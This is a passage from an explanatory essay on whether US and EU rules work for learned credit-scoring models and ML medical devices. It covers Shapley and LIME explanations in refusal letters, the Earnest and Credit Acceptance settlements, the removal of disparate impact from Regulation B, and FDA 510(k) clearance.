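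Which of the two answers she was given would affect what she did next. If she paid her cards down to 10%, she would score 105 and pass, perhaps within a few months. Waiting for her history to lengthen, without changing her card balances, would take ten years.

With only two factors, a letter would probably list both, and the choice of method would affect only their order. With 40 factors and room for four, the choice determines which ones the applicant sees. Lenders with ordinary scorecards have always faced this choice, so machine learning didn't create it. The comparison with people near the pass mark seems more useful to an applicant, because those are the people she needs to resemble to get a loan, but Regulation B gives it no priority. Because the two approved methods can give such different results, requiring a third method's results to be "substantially similar" to those of either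 one is not a demanding test.

### Dividing up the score of a learned model

A learned model has no table of points for each factor, so the lender has to work out afterwards how much each input contributed to the score. The most common approach comes from cooperative game theory. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide a team's winnings among players when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. To explain a credit score, analysts treat the inputs as the players and the score as the winnings.

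The calculation starts from the average score of a comparison group. The analyst then switches the inputs one at a time from the group's values to the applicant's, and notes how far the score moves at each switch. The size of a move may depend on which inputs she has already switched, so she repeats the exercise for every possible order and averages the results. That average is the input's Shapley value. For input *i* in a model with *n* inputs, the formula is

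*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the average score when the inputs in *S* take the applicant's values and the others take the comparison group's, so the second bracket is the change in that average when *i* also takes the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley values of all the inputs add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the group's average.

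On the two-factor scorecard, the order of switching makes no difference, and the Shapley values are the shortfalls in the table with a minus sign, either −30 and −35 or −50 and −5, depending on the comparison group. Somebody has to choose that group before calculating anything, so the formula can't be used to decide which answer is right.

The number of sets doubles with every extra input, so nobody can work through them all for a model with 600 inputs. Software approximates the answer instead, most often with the SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) package. Another technique, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), generates made-up cases similar to the applicant's, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear formula to the resulting scores. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation.

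### What overlap and interaction add

Learned models tend to use many inputs that measure nearly the same thing. Suppose the lender replaces the single utilisation figure with ten related ones, such as this month's utilisation, the average over the past year and the highest on any one card, and the model gives each a tenth of the weight. The applicant who lost 50 points on utilisation now loses 5 points on each of the ten. If she loses 6 points on each of four unrelated inputs, the letter lists those four and omits utilisation, even though she lost more than twice as many points on utilisation as on the four combined. The lender can prevent this by adding up the points lost on related inputs before ranking them, but somebody then has to decide which inputs belong together. Retraining can also move weight from one overlapping input to another while hardly changing anyone's score, so two identical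 applicants who apply a month apart might receive different letters.

Overlap also causes problems within the Shapley calculation. Mixing the applicant's values with other people's can produce an impossible person, such as one with three years of credit history and a card opened eight years ago. No such person appears in the model's training data, so the resulting score may be meaningless. An analyst can avoid this by borrowing values only from people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already switched. But this method can assign part of the blame to an input that the model doesn't use, merely because that input is correlated with another. That would fit poorly with the commentary, which limits the reasons to factors that the system actually scored.

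In a learned model, the effect of one input can also depend on another. Suppose a model deducts 40 points only from applicants who have both high utilisation and a short history. If the analyst switches the two inputs, one at a time, to the values of an applicant with both problems, the first switch changes nothing and the second lowers the score by 40 points, whichever input goes first. Averaged over the two orders, each input gets −20. If the model instead deducts 40 points from applicants who have either problem or both, the first switch lowers the score by 40 points and the second changes nothing, so each input again gets −20.

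The two models yield the same Shapley values and the same letter, but paying down her cards would recover all 40 points for the applicant under the first model and none under the second. Both explanations are mathematically exact, but neither tells her whether paying down her cards would raise her score, which is what she most needs to know. A scorecard that only adds points can't produce this problem. A loan officer could, if he thought heavy borrowing was fine for people with long credit histories, but the applicant could ask him.

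### How well do the explanation tools work?

In a collaboration between Stanford researchers and the nonprofit FinRegLab, Blattner and colleagues tested these tools on real credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The team built four models that predict default. They ranged from a logistic regression (a traditional statistical model) with just over forty inputs to a neural network with several hundred, according to FinRegLab's shorter companion report, *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). Seven companies that sell explanation software took part in the project, and the team added open-source tools.

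For the part on adverse action notices, the researchers sampled 3,000 applicants whose estimated chance of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Tools from five companies and four open-source tools were used to identify the four inputs that drove each refusal, which gave nine sets of answers for most models. Four sets ranked inputs by how much they raised the applicant's estimated risk, according to SHAP. Two ranked them by the size of the SHAP value in either direction, so they could include a factor that had counted in the applicant's favour. The other three used LIME.

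Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's refusals, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, for each refused applicant, they looked for another who closely matched on the four named inputs and checked whether the model approved the match. If those inputs explained the refusals, the model should have refused most of the matches too. In the second, they improved the four named inputs and recalculated the refused applicant's chance of default.

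| On the complex models | Matching applicants whom the model approved | Refused applicants who passed after the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by harm to the applicant | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| Four inputs picked at random | 33% | 2% |

The good SHAP tools clearly identified some of the real reasons for refusals. LIME did little better than chance on the complex models, but it did reasonably well on the logistic regression and beat SHAP there on the second test. A lender that chooses the wrong tool can therefore send much worse refusal letters, and applicants could not tell by reading them.

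The 13% result is less encouraging, because improving all four named inputs would not have changed the decision for most applicants. Many of them started far above the 10% threshold, and changing four inputs has a limited effect in a model with hundreds. The first test is also more lenient. Two people who match on four inputs will usually be similar on related inputs too, so a tool could do well by naming an input closely related to the true reason.

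Different tools also often gave different reasons for the same refusal. When two of the good SHAP tools explained a complex model's refusal of the same applicant, they shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Some of the differences were between near-duplicate inputs, and grouping inputs by the kind of information they contain raised the overlap on the complex models to about 2.3. An applicant refused by two lenders using the same model but different explanation tools could get two defensible letters that share only about half their reasons.

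The researchers also asked the companies to find each refused applicant a realistic path to approval within a year. For the two simpler models, most approaches proposed seven or eight changes on average, which would have won approval for 80% of applicants under the logistic regression and 66% under a small neural network. For the two complex models, the averages were 62 and 137 changes. These counts somewhat exaggerate the burden on the applicant, since paying off one card alters many inputs at once, but that many changes can't be listed in four reasons.

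The credit bureau made the researchers hide the names of some inputs, so they couldn't test the last step, in which a lender translates inputs into stock phrases such as "length of employment". That step reduces several hundred inputs to four phrases, and it can introduce errors into an explanation that was correct until then. The researchers also kept each company's results anonymous, so a lender can't use the study to choose a supplier. JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation were among the funders, although the findings don't flatter anyone.

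### Would exact sums or simpler models solve the problem?

The industry replies that for some models, including the tree-based ones lenders commonly use, software can calculate Shapley values exactly instead of approximating them. It also replies that a lender can constrain the model so that its behaviour is easy to explain. Companies such as Zest AI and Stratyfy sell software for building and explaining credit models, so they have an interest in lenders accepting one answer or the other. In its description of itself in the study, Stratyfy promises "the level of understanding and control that regulated institutions require".

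Calculating Shapley values exactly helps less than it seems to. Every value in the examples above was exact, yet the applicant had two different main reasons under one scorecard and identical reasons under two very different models. Someone still has to choose the comparison group and decide whether ten measures of utilisation should count as one.

Constraints are more promising, and they may reduce accuracy only slightly. Blattner and colleagues measured accuracy as, roughly, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. Their logistic regression scored 0.820 and their unconstrained tree-based model 0.871. The six models built by companies scored between 0.844 and 0.871. In one of the six, a tree-based model, the company had constrained each input to push risk in only one direction. The constraint therefore lowered the score by at most 0.027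 and possibly by almost nothing, but the results are anonymous, so they don't show which score belongs to the constrained model.

That constraint isn't enough, however. Both 40-point models satisfy it, because higher utilisation never helps anyone in either. To make four reasons dependable, a lender would also have to limit interactions and remove near-duplicate inputs, and the study didn't measure what the lender would lose by doing so. The lender would still have to choose a comparison group, but it could at least choose once, record why and keep to that choice.

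### Earnest and the drop-down menu

In a Massachusetts case, the reasons given were allegedly wrong because of a much cruder fault. On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a settlement with Earnest Operations, a private student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office set out its allegations in the settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, but Earnest denied them and admitted nothing.

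When Earnest employees declined an application by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Programmers had fixed the list in the company's database, and some versions lacked education variables that the company's models scored, such as the applicant's degree type, the rank of her school and the school's loan default rate. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee picked one that was. An applicant who lost points for her college might therefore have been told that she was refused because of her income.

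Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When this model failed to produce a specific reason, the company sent the application to an employee, who had to determine why the underwriting model had declined it without being able to inspect that model.

These two failures have different causes. The menu would have produced wrong letters with any scorecard, because an employee could know the real reason and have no way to enter it. In the second case, perhaps nobody knew the reason, and the company had a person make what was in effect an educated guess. That comes much closer to a breakdown of the assumption behind Regulation B. In both cases the applicant received a specific and plausible reason, so neither she nor an examiner who read only the letter would have noticed a problem. But anyone who compared the menu with the list of the model's inputs could have found the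 first failure in an afternoon. The office doesn't say how many letters were wrong.

This is only partly an AI case. The refinancing model began as a scorecard, with variables and weights that people chose because they expected them to predict default. Until 2018, underwriters could also overrule it on approval and price, although written policy required a senior credit officer or committee to agree to each exception. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to balance them. For example, an underwriter could offer a discount to someone who worked at a top law firm. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. Internal messages included discussion of individual underwriters' biases.

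Most of the other allegations concern discrimination. Until 13 September 2017 the refinancing model scored applicants partly on their school's Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for the average rate at which the school's borrowers default. According to the office, this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to lose points than White ones. This is a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice harmed a protected group more than others without adequate justification. The CFPB has since ended this "effects test" under Regulation B. Until 30 June 2023 Earnest also automatically refused anyone who lacked at least a green card, before they could submit a full application and without considering whether they could repay.

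The office alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact or checked its underwriters' decisions for fair lending problems. The company then designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. Anything arbitrary in the old weights and the underwriters' exceptions could therefore carry over into a system that looked more objective. Company policy required the compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the fair lending policy, but the officer never received any.

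In the settlement, Earnest agreed to stop using the school default rate and school rank, to drop the immigration rule if any of it remained, and to test its models for fair lending every year. It must keep each applicant's inputs, the model's prediction and the decision, so that somebody can later check a refusal against its letter. It must also have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models and to validate the accuracy of each reason on every notice. Regulation B requires accurate reasons but doesn't tell a lender what kind of model to use, so the settlement goes further on this point. The $2.5 million went to the state, which may pass it on to consumers but doesn't have to. The agreement doesn't require Earnest to write again to people who received the wrong reasons.

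### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

The CFPB had twice warned lenders about problems of this kind. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. As Blattner and colleagues note, a footnote reminded lenders that they must validate the accuracy of any technique that explains a complex model by approximating it. The circular didn't say how.

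CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that lenders may not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms if none of those reasons accurately and specifically describes why they refused credit. A law firm's summary, *CFPB Circular 2023-03*, gives the example of an AI system that refuses someone because of her profession. For that refusal, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. Stock phrases appeal to lenders because they reduce legal uncertainty and reveal little about how a lender judges risk. The circular was meant to prevent the kind of menu that the state said Earnest used.

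The CFPB (2025) withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many of its other guidance documents. The agency's list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, includes the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the 2023 one.

Withdrawing the circulars did not remove the duty to give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the statute. The circulars were policy statements addressed to the authorities that enforce the law. The commentary still requires accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models. Massachusetts based its allegations about Earnest's letters on the statute and Regulation B, and announced the settlement two months after the withdrawal.

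The more serious loss is probably the footnote on validation. A lender can still infer from the accuracy requirement that it should test its explanation tool, but the commentary doesn't mention these tools. Given the gap between 4% and 28% in the first test, a lender that never checks its tool runs a considerable risk of giving inaccurate reasons in its letters. In July 2023, FinRegLab had suggested that regulators go further than the circular did and define the key qualities of a trustworthy explanation tool.

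### The European answer, over a €10 phone contract

In the European Union, a person can ask for an explanation that is in some ways fuller. The leading case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. It replied that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and the information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good.

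The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In its SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, however complex the system is.

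An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the customer should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and a list of other scores for comparison. The EU judges held that a complex formula would not satisfy the duty, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. They suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. They also held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference between the favourable result it had sent her and the unfavourable one that lost her the contract.

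A what-if answer would distinguish the two 40-point models that have the same Shapley values. The lender would have to say that lower utilisation alone would have recovered the points under the first model but changed nothing under the second. An American letter, by contrast, would only need to list "credit card utilisation" and "length of credit history". But what-if answers also become less informative as models grow. If no single change would have altered the result, as must often be true of a model that needs 62 adjustments, the lender can truthfully say so and the applicant will learn very little.

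Dun & Bradstreet also argued that protecting its trade secrets excused it from saying more, a concern that American lenders share. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. This procedure lets someone with access to the protected details check whether an explanation is true, which a refused applicant may not be able to do herself.

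However, the person has to ask for the explanation, and may have to go to court to get it. An Austrian court found against the company in October 2019, and its decision became final. The company supplied nothing further, the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the decision, and the customer went back to court. The EU ruling came more than five years after the first judgment and sent the case back to Vienna. Under Regulation B, an American applicant should receive the reasons for a refusal, or at least notice of her right to them, within 30 days.

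## Do fair lending and affordability rules work when a score replaces the underwriter?

A woman can't tell from a refusal letter, even one that gives the true reasons, whether the lender turns away women more often than men. US law has had two bans on discrimination in lending. The ban on disparate treatment covers treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. The ban on disparate impact, which Massachusetts invoked over Earnest's use of school default rates, also covers neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised both under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 21 July 2026 it has recognised only disparate treatment, which is much harder to apply to a learned model than disparate impact.

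### Looking for a motive

A ban on disparate treatment works for a loan officer because he has motives and leaves evidence of them. A lawyer can question him under oath, read his emails and look for men he approved whose files were similar to those of a woman he rejected. An investigator can send him a man and a woman with matching finances and see whom he turns down.

Direct use of a protected characteristic is easier to detect in a model than in a loan officer's decisions, because an examiner can check the list of inputs for sex, for example, in a few minutes. Sex is rarely on the list, since Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking car loan applicants about their sex or race. But a model can still infer these characteristics from inputs that the law permits.

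Suppose half of a lender's applicants are women, and 40% of the women but 10% of the men work part time. The odds that a part-time worker is a woman are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Suppose also that a gap of more than a year between jobs is three times as common among women as among men, and otherwise unrelated to part-time work. The odds for an applicant with both are then 12 to 1, or 92%. One more clue that is twice as common among women raises them to 24 to 1, or 96%. A learned model may have hundreds of such clues, and each could have a plausible connection to repayment.

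The training program keeps any combination of inputs that helps predict default in the old loans. If women missed more payments on those loans, perhaps because earlier lenders had charged them more, a combination that identifies women will improve the predictions, and the program will keep it even though it isn't designed to identify women. Lawyers call an input or combination that stands in for a protected characteristic a proxy.

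A model can also disadvantage women without identifying them. Suppose men's career gaps usually follow a dismissal and predict missed payments, while women's usually follow a birth and do not predict them. A simple scorecard built mostly on men's loans would deduct points for every gap. A more complex model that distinguished the two kinds of gap would treat women better, even if it did so by inferring sex. Deleting every input correlated with sex therefore does not reliably prevent the disadvantage.

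If a court asked the developers of either model why they had disadvantaged women, they could truthfully answer that nobody had thought about women.

### Approval rates of 60% and 42%

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a lender, and its model approves 600 of the men and 420 of the women. The women's approval rate divided by the men's is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. A rival model predicts default equally well but approves 600 men and 510 women, which gives a ratio of 0.85. (They need not be the same 600 men.)

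The ratio of 0.70 doesn't show disparate treatment. It might lead a lawyer to look for a motive, but if she finds none, the lender hasn't violated the ban on disparate treatment, even though the rival model exists.

Disparate impact, which Regulation B called the "effects test", involved three steps. The first was whether the practice had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group. Credit law set no cut-off, although US employment agencies treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The second was whether the practice met a legitimate business need, and predicting default is clearly such a need. The third was whether the lender could reasonably meet that need as well by less disparate means. The lender would struggle at this step, because the rival model would meet the need equally well and approve 90 more women.

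| What the lender did | Disparate treatment? | Fails the effects test? |
|---|---|---|
| Used sex as an input | Yes | Not needed |
| Added an input in order to refuse women | Yes, if someone can prove the intention | Probably |
| Used a model that rebuilt sex by accident | Not without intention, under the 2026 rule | Yes, if an equally good model does less harm |
| Kept the 0.70 model despite the 0.85 rival | No | Probably |
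| Kept the 0.70 model when every fairer one predicted much worse | No | Probably not |
| Refused one woman because of a stranger's debt | No | No |

Automation has made the third step of this old legal test, identifying a less discriminatory alternative, considerably easier to apply. When people made the decisions, lenders had no practical way to test hundreds of alternatives, but a developer can train 300 versions of a model over a weekend. When inputs overlap heavily, many formulas predict default about equally well but give different results for applicants near the threshold. The developer can vary the inputs and settings, or change the training program to give up a little accuracy for a smaller gap, and then compare the results.

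It also made the test harder to finish. A lender can never prove that no better model exists, because a critic can always train another. The accuracy comparison also leaves out the women the first model rejected, so it may understate how accurate the rival model is.

### What examiners found at card and auto lenders

In January 2025, while the effects test still applied, the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reported on recent examinations of credit card and auto lenders that used scoring models, some built with machine learning. The agency named no lenders and gave no figures for the disparities. It uses the plural "institutions" even when a finding concerns only one, so outsiders cannot tell how common the problems were.

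Examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants to the card lenders had disproportionately negative outcomes in approvals and pricing compared with White applicants. Some scoring models contributed to disparities in several card products, particularly for Black applicants. The lenders had not searched adequately for less discriminatory models when training, developing and monitoring their own.

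So the examiners searched for alternative models with open-source software, keeping each lender's credit strategy, learning algorithm and external settings. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that seemed able to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. This is better evidence than any invented example that the 0.85 rival can exist. But it is only a promising test result, because the CFPB did not publish the size of the improvement and no lender had yet used the alternatives on real applicants.

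The examiners told the card lenders to test their models for disparities. If a lender found one, it had to document the specific business need the model served and how it would judge whether the model met it. It then had to consider a range of alternative models, including ones generated automatically, measure how each affected accuracy, and record why it chose the model it did. The lenders had begun to do this by the time the report came out.

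Some of the auto lenders' models had more than a thousand inputs, including many that lenders had not traditionally used. The lenders had no process for adequately reviewing inputs for fair lending risks before putting them into a model. Reviewing them one at a time would not have been enough, because several inputs can combine to act as a proxy for race or sex. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, and a proxy may need three or four inputs. A quicker check is to train a second model to predict race or sex from all the inputs. If it predicts well, the inputs contain that information, although this doesn't prove the credit model uses it.

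The auto lenders' own analysis identified the inputs that best predicted protected characteristics, but the lenders kept some of those inputs without evidence of a clear business justification. An input could stay if the analysis showed that it improved accuracy at all, and nobody had to establish by how much. This comes close to a silent failure, because staff identified the risky inputs and then did nothing about them. The examiners ordered the lenders to review each input's connection with creditworthiness and its potential as a proxy before using it, and to assess whether less discriminatory models would meet their needs.

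Auto lenders also had not checked whether their method of choosing reasons for refusal letters was accurate. Examiners told them to test it and were still reviewing their reports on the tests in January 2025.

### The Apple Card inquiry

Two people can get very different results from a lender for lawful reasons. In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar experiences. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state.

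The department reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, by disparate treatment or disparate impact. Many who complained had assumed that spouses who share their finances should get the same terms, but lenders are allowed to assess each person's own credit record. A wife who is only an authorised user of her husband's card may have a much thinner record than he does. But the department criticised the bank's poor customer service and lack of transparency, which had helped to cause the public scandal.

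A married couple can compare only two credit limits, but the department could compare hundreds of thousands of decisions by the same system. That would have been much harder if hundreds of officers had made the decisions. However, comparing men and women with similar credit records leaves out differences in the records themselves. If women more often have thin records because the household's cards are in their husbands' names, a model can treat similar records alike and still give women lower limits on average. Under the effects test, the question is whether the lender could predict default as well without penalising thin records so heavily.

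### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published its new rule amending Regulation B, which had referred to the effects test since 1977. The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for that test. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, writes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that a claim under the regulation will now require proof of intentional discrimination.

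The agency bases this on the statute's wording. It argues that some other anti-discrimination laws contain language providing for disparate impact and this one doesn't, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* reports that the agency also points out that the Supreme Court has not allowed such claims under every anti-discrimination law.

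In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. It held that an anti-discrimination law covers such claims when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to people's mindset, and when this reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home for a prohibited reason, which describes a consequence. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids a lender to discriminate "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, which is easier to read as referring to the lender's reasons.

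NCLC replies that the Supreme Court interpreted the same phrase in *Griggs*, the 1971 employment case that established the effects test, and that committee reports in both houses of Congress in the 1970s said the test should apply to credit. Congress has since amended the statute several times without changing the test, and federal agencies agreed for decades that it applied. The agency's reading of the words seems simpler, but its critics seem to have a better account of what Congress wanted. Judges now decide what a statute means without deferring to the agency, so neither version of the regulation settles the question. But recent Supreme Court majorities have given committee reports little weight, which works against the critics.

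The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the federal court in Washington in May 2026. It argues that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and analysed the costs inadequately, and that the acting director lacked authority to issue it. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case was pending, so the rule took effect on schedule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, an announcement for the National Consumer Law Center.

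Lenders still may not use neutral criteria as intentional proxies for protected traits, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Fair Housing Act still covers mortgages and other credit connected with a home, and disparate impact claims remain possible under it, although the US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on them. For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, protection from disparate impact now depends mostly on the applicant's state. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that disparate impact may violate state law. If the woman who wants $15,000 for a used car lives in a state without such protection, the 0.70 model is probably legal even though the rival model is available.

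Federal examiners are also less likely to check for disparate impact. The OCC has removed references to it from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending examinations, according to Cooley.

A practical argument for the rule is that a lender can avoid intentional discrimination but can't be sure that nobody will find a fairer model. Lawyers at Winthrop & Weinstine expect the change to lower banks' compliance and litigation risk. Another argument is that statistical gaps can reflect differences in income or debt that the lender didn't cause. But the old test already allowed for that, since a lender could keep a model with a large gap if the model met a real need and no reasonable alternative met it equally well.

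The rule's effect on testing is more worrying. Its commentary covers a proxy only if someone designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals", whereas the examiners of January 2025 looked for proxies without requiring evidence of intention. A lender that never tests its model can honestly say it did not know the model contained a proxy for sex. If it tests, finds the proxy and keeps it, a plaintiff can argue that it then applied the proxy intentionally. The word "advantaging" may also make a lender nervous about choosing the 0.85 model because it approves more women. Nobody knows how courts will treat either argument, but a cautious compliance department could easily conclude that not testing is safer.

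Removing the effects test is an open change to the law, but the rules that remain are more likely to fail silently. A lender can document that neither race nor sex is among its model's 600 inputs, and an examiner can confirm it, without either of them learning the race or sex of the applicants the model rejects.

### When a lender can profit from a loan that fails

Affordability rules deal with the opposite mistake, a loan that the lender should have refused. Federal law requires mortgage lenders and credit card issuers to consider whether a borrower can repay, but no equivalent rule covers most car loans, so state officials rely on general consumer protection law. Borrowers also get some protection because an underwriter who expects an applicant to default will normally refuse the loan to keep the lender from losing money.

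That protection fails if the lender makes money anyway. On 17 September 2026, 40 states and the District of Columbia announced a settlement with Credit Acceptance, one of the largest US companies financing cars for people with poor credit. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement With Subprime Auto Lender* (2026), the company gave each loan a score that predicted the percentage it would collect from all sources. In some cases the company predicted that it would not recover even the principal. The states alleged that it made loans it knew or should have known borrowers could not afford. Credit Acceptance denied wrongdoing.

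The lender can profit because it can pay the dealer less than the customer borrows. Suppose a customer agrees to pay $20,000 over the life of a loan, $12,000 in principal and $8,000 in interest. With a score of 55%, the lender expects to collect $11,000 from her payments, from selling the car if it repossesses it, and from suing her for the rest. That is $1,000 less than the principal. But if the lender pays the dealer $8,000 for the contract, it expects to be $3,000 ahead, before its own costs and any later payments to the dealer. The customer may lose the car and still owe $9,000.

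The prediction can be perfectly accurate, and its accuracy helps the lender work out how little to pay the dealer. Credit Acceptance's *2025 Annual Report* compares the company's first forecast of collections on each year's loans with what it now expects to collect. For loans made from 2006 to 2025, the first forecasts averaged 68.4% and the latest average 68.6%. (A rate of 68% doesn't mean that 32% of borrowers defaulted, since some may have paid early and avoided interest.) A bank's validator would be very pleased with those results. Forecasts for single years were sometimes far off. The company first expected to collect 67.5% on its 2022 loans and now expects 59.3%, yet it still expects those loans to earn a profit after the cost of capital.

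Credit Acceptance calls it a misconception that its success depends on borrowers' distress, and says it would make the most money if they all repaid. That may well be true, but the company might not lose money on borrowers who don't repay, and only a loss would give it a reason to refuse them.

Even a score that predicted each borrower's default would not measure affordability. A woman who keeps up her car payments by falling behind on rent counts as a success in the lender's data. *Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, describes an example from the court papers in which a mother of two who earned $950 a month got a loan with monthly payments of $260. Credit Acceptance collected $8,400 from her, equal to about 32 payments, and her car was repossessed twice. An underwriter who had to ask whether she could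 live on the remaining $690 would have had to think about her rent and food, but a lender can use a score that forecasts collections without anyone asking that question.

This isn't clearly a case about machine learning. Credit Acceptance describes its scorecard as a statistical model that uses credit bureau data, details of the customer, vehicle and dealer, and terms such as the down payment. It built the first version in 1998 and has revised it when results differed from forecasts. The scorecard is probably a learned system in the broad sense that someone fitted it to data. But the company's report doesn't call it "machine learning", a term it uses for other tools, such as one that recommends cars for dealers to stock. The complaint against the company is about what the score predicted and how the company used the prediction, and it doesn't depend on the type of model or on whether anyone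 could explain it.

The score may even have made the states' case easier. They had to show what the company knew or should have known, and an underwriter's private doubts about a customer would have been hard to prove. The score was the company's own prediction for each loan, and borrowers didn't have access to it. When the CFPB and New York sued in 2023, Credit Acceptance (2023) argued in its motion to dismiss that it had no duty to disclose the score. The CFPB left the case in April 2025.

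Under the settlement, the company will pay $60 million to borrowers with particularly risky loans and forgive $634 million of debt. It must also warn customers about the risk of default and tell them what the car is worth before they sign, but a person who needs a car to get to work may sign anyway. Other terms change the company's incentives. For seven years, it may not finance certain customers' cars at more than 109% of retail book value. If certain risky loans fail within 12 or 18 months, it must cancel 95% of what the customer owes and may not sue for the rest.

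In the $20,000 example, an early default would now cost the lender most of what it had hoped to collect in court, which would give it a reason to refuse the loan or lend less. If the customer kept paying until month 20, the lender could still pursue her for the full balance.

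## Does medical device clearance work for software that learns?

A US lender can start using a new credit model without anyone's permission, but a company usually needs the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) permission before it can sell software that measures hearts on ultrasound scans. Some software that advises clinicians, though, falls outside the device rules.

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes three main routes to the market. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to supply evidence of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, which creates a category that later devices can fall under. A device substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as its predicate, can go through 510(k) clearance.

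Almost every learned system takes the third route. The FDA authorised 168 devices with machine learning in 2024, 159 of them through 510(k) (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). The median review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 for De Novo, so a company that can find a predicate has a good reason to choose 510(k).

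### Clearing a program that measures hearts

Suppose a company has software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. A healthy heart's ejection fraction is usually above 50%, and one below 40% normally leads to treatment.

The company first states the software's intended use, such as measuring heart function in adults from ultrasound images. Then it looks for a predicate with the same intended use. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the predicate determines the product's classification, the special controls that apply to it (requirements for a whole type of device, such as particular tests or warnings) and the safety and effectiveness information that the company needs to match.

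Next, the company compares its software's technology with the predicate's. If the two work differently, the company must show that its software is as safe and effective as the predicate, and that the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. It might run the software on 400 stored scans that cardiologists have measured, and show that the software's average error is no larger than the predicate's. If the FDA agrees that the two are substantially equivalent, the company can start selling the software.

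None of this requires a new trial with patients. The reasoning is that the predicate already has a record of safe use, and a similar device should behave in much the same way. That makes sense for a blood pressure cuff with a new type of valve. Stored scans are also a fairly good test of measurement software, since the company can check thousands of them in a day without risk to anyone. But they can't show whether a hurried sonographer will feed in the right images, or whether a cardiologist will believe a wrong figure.

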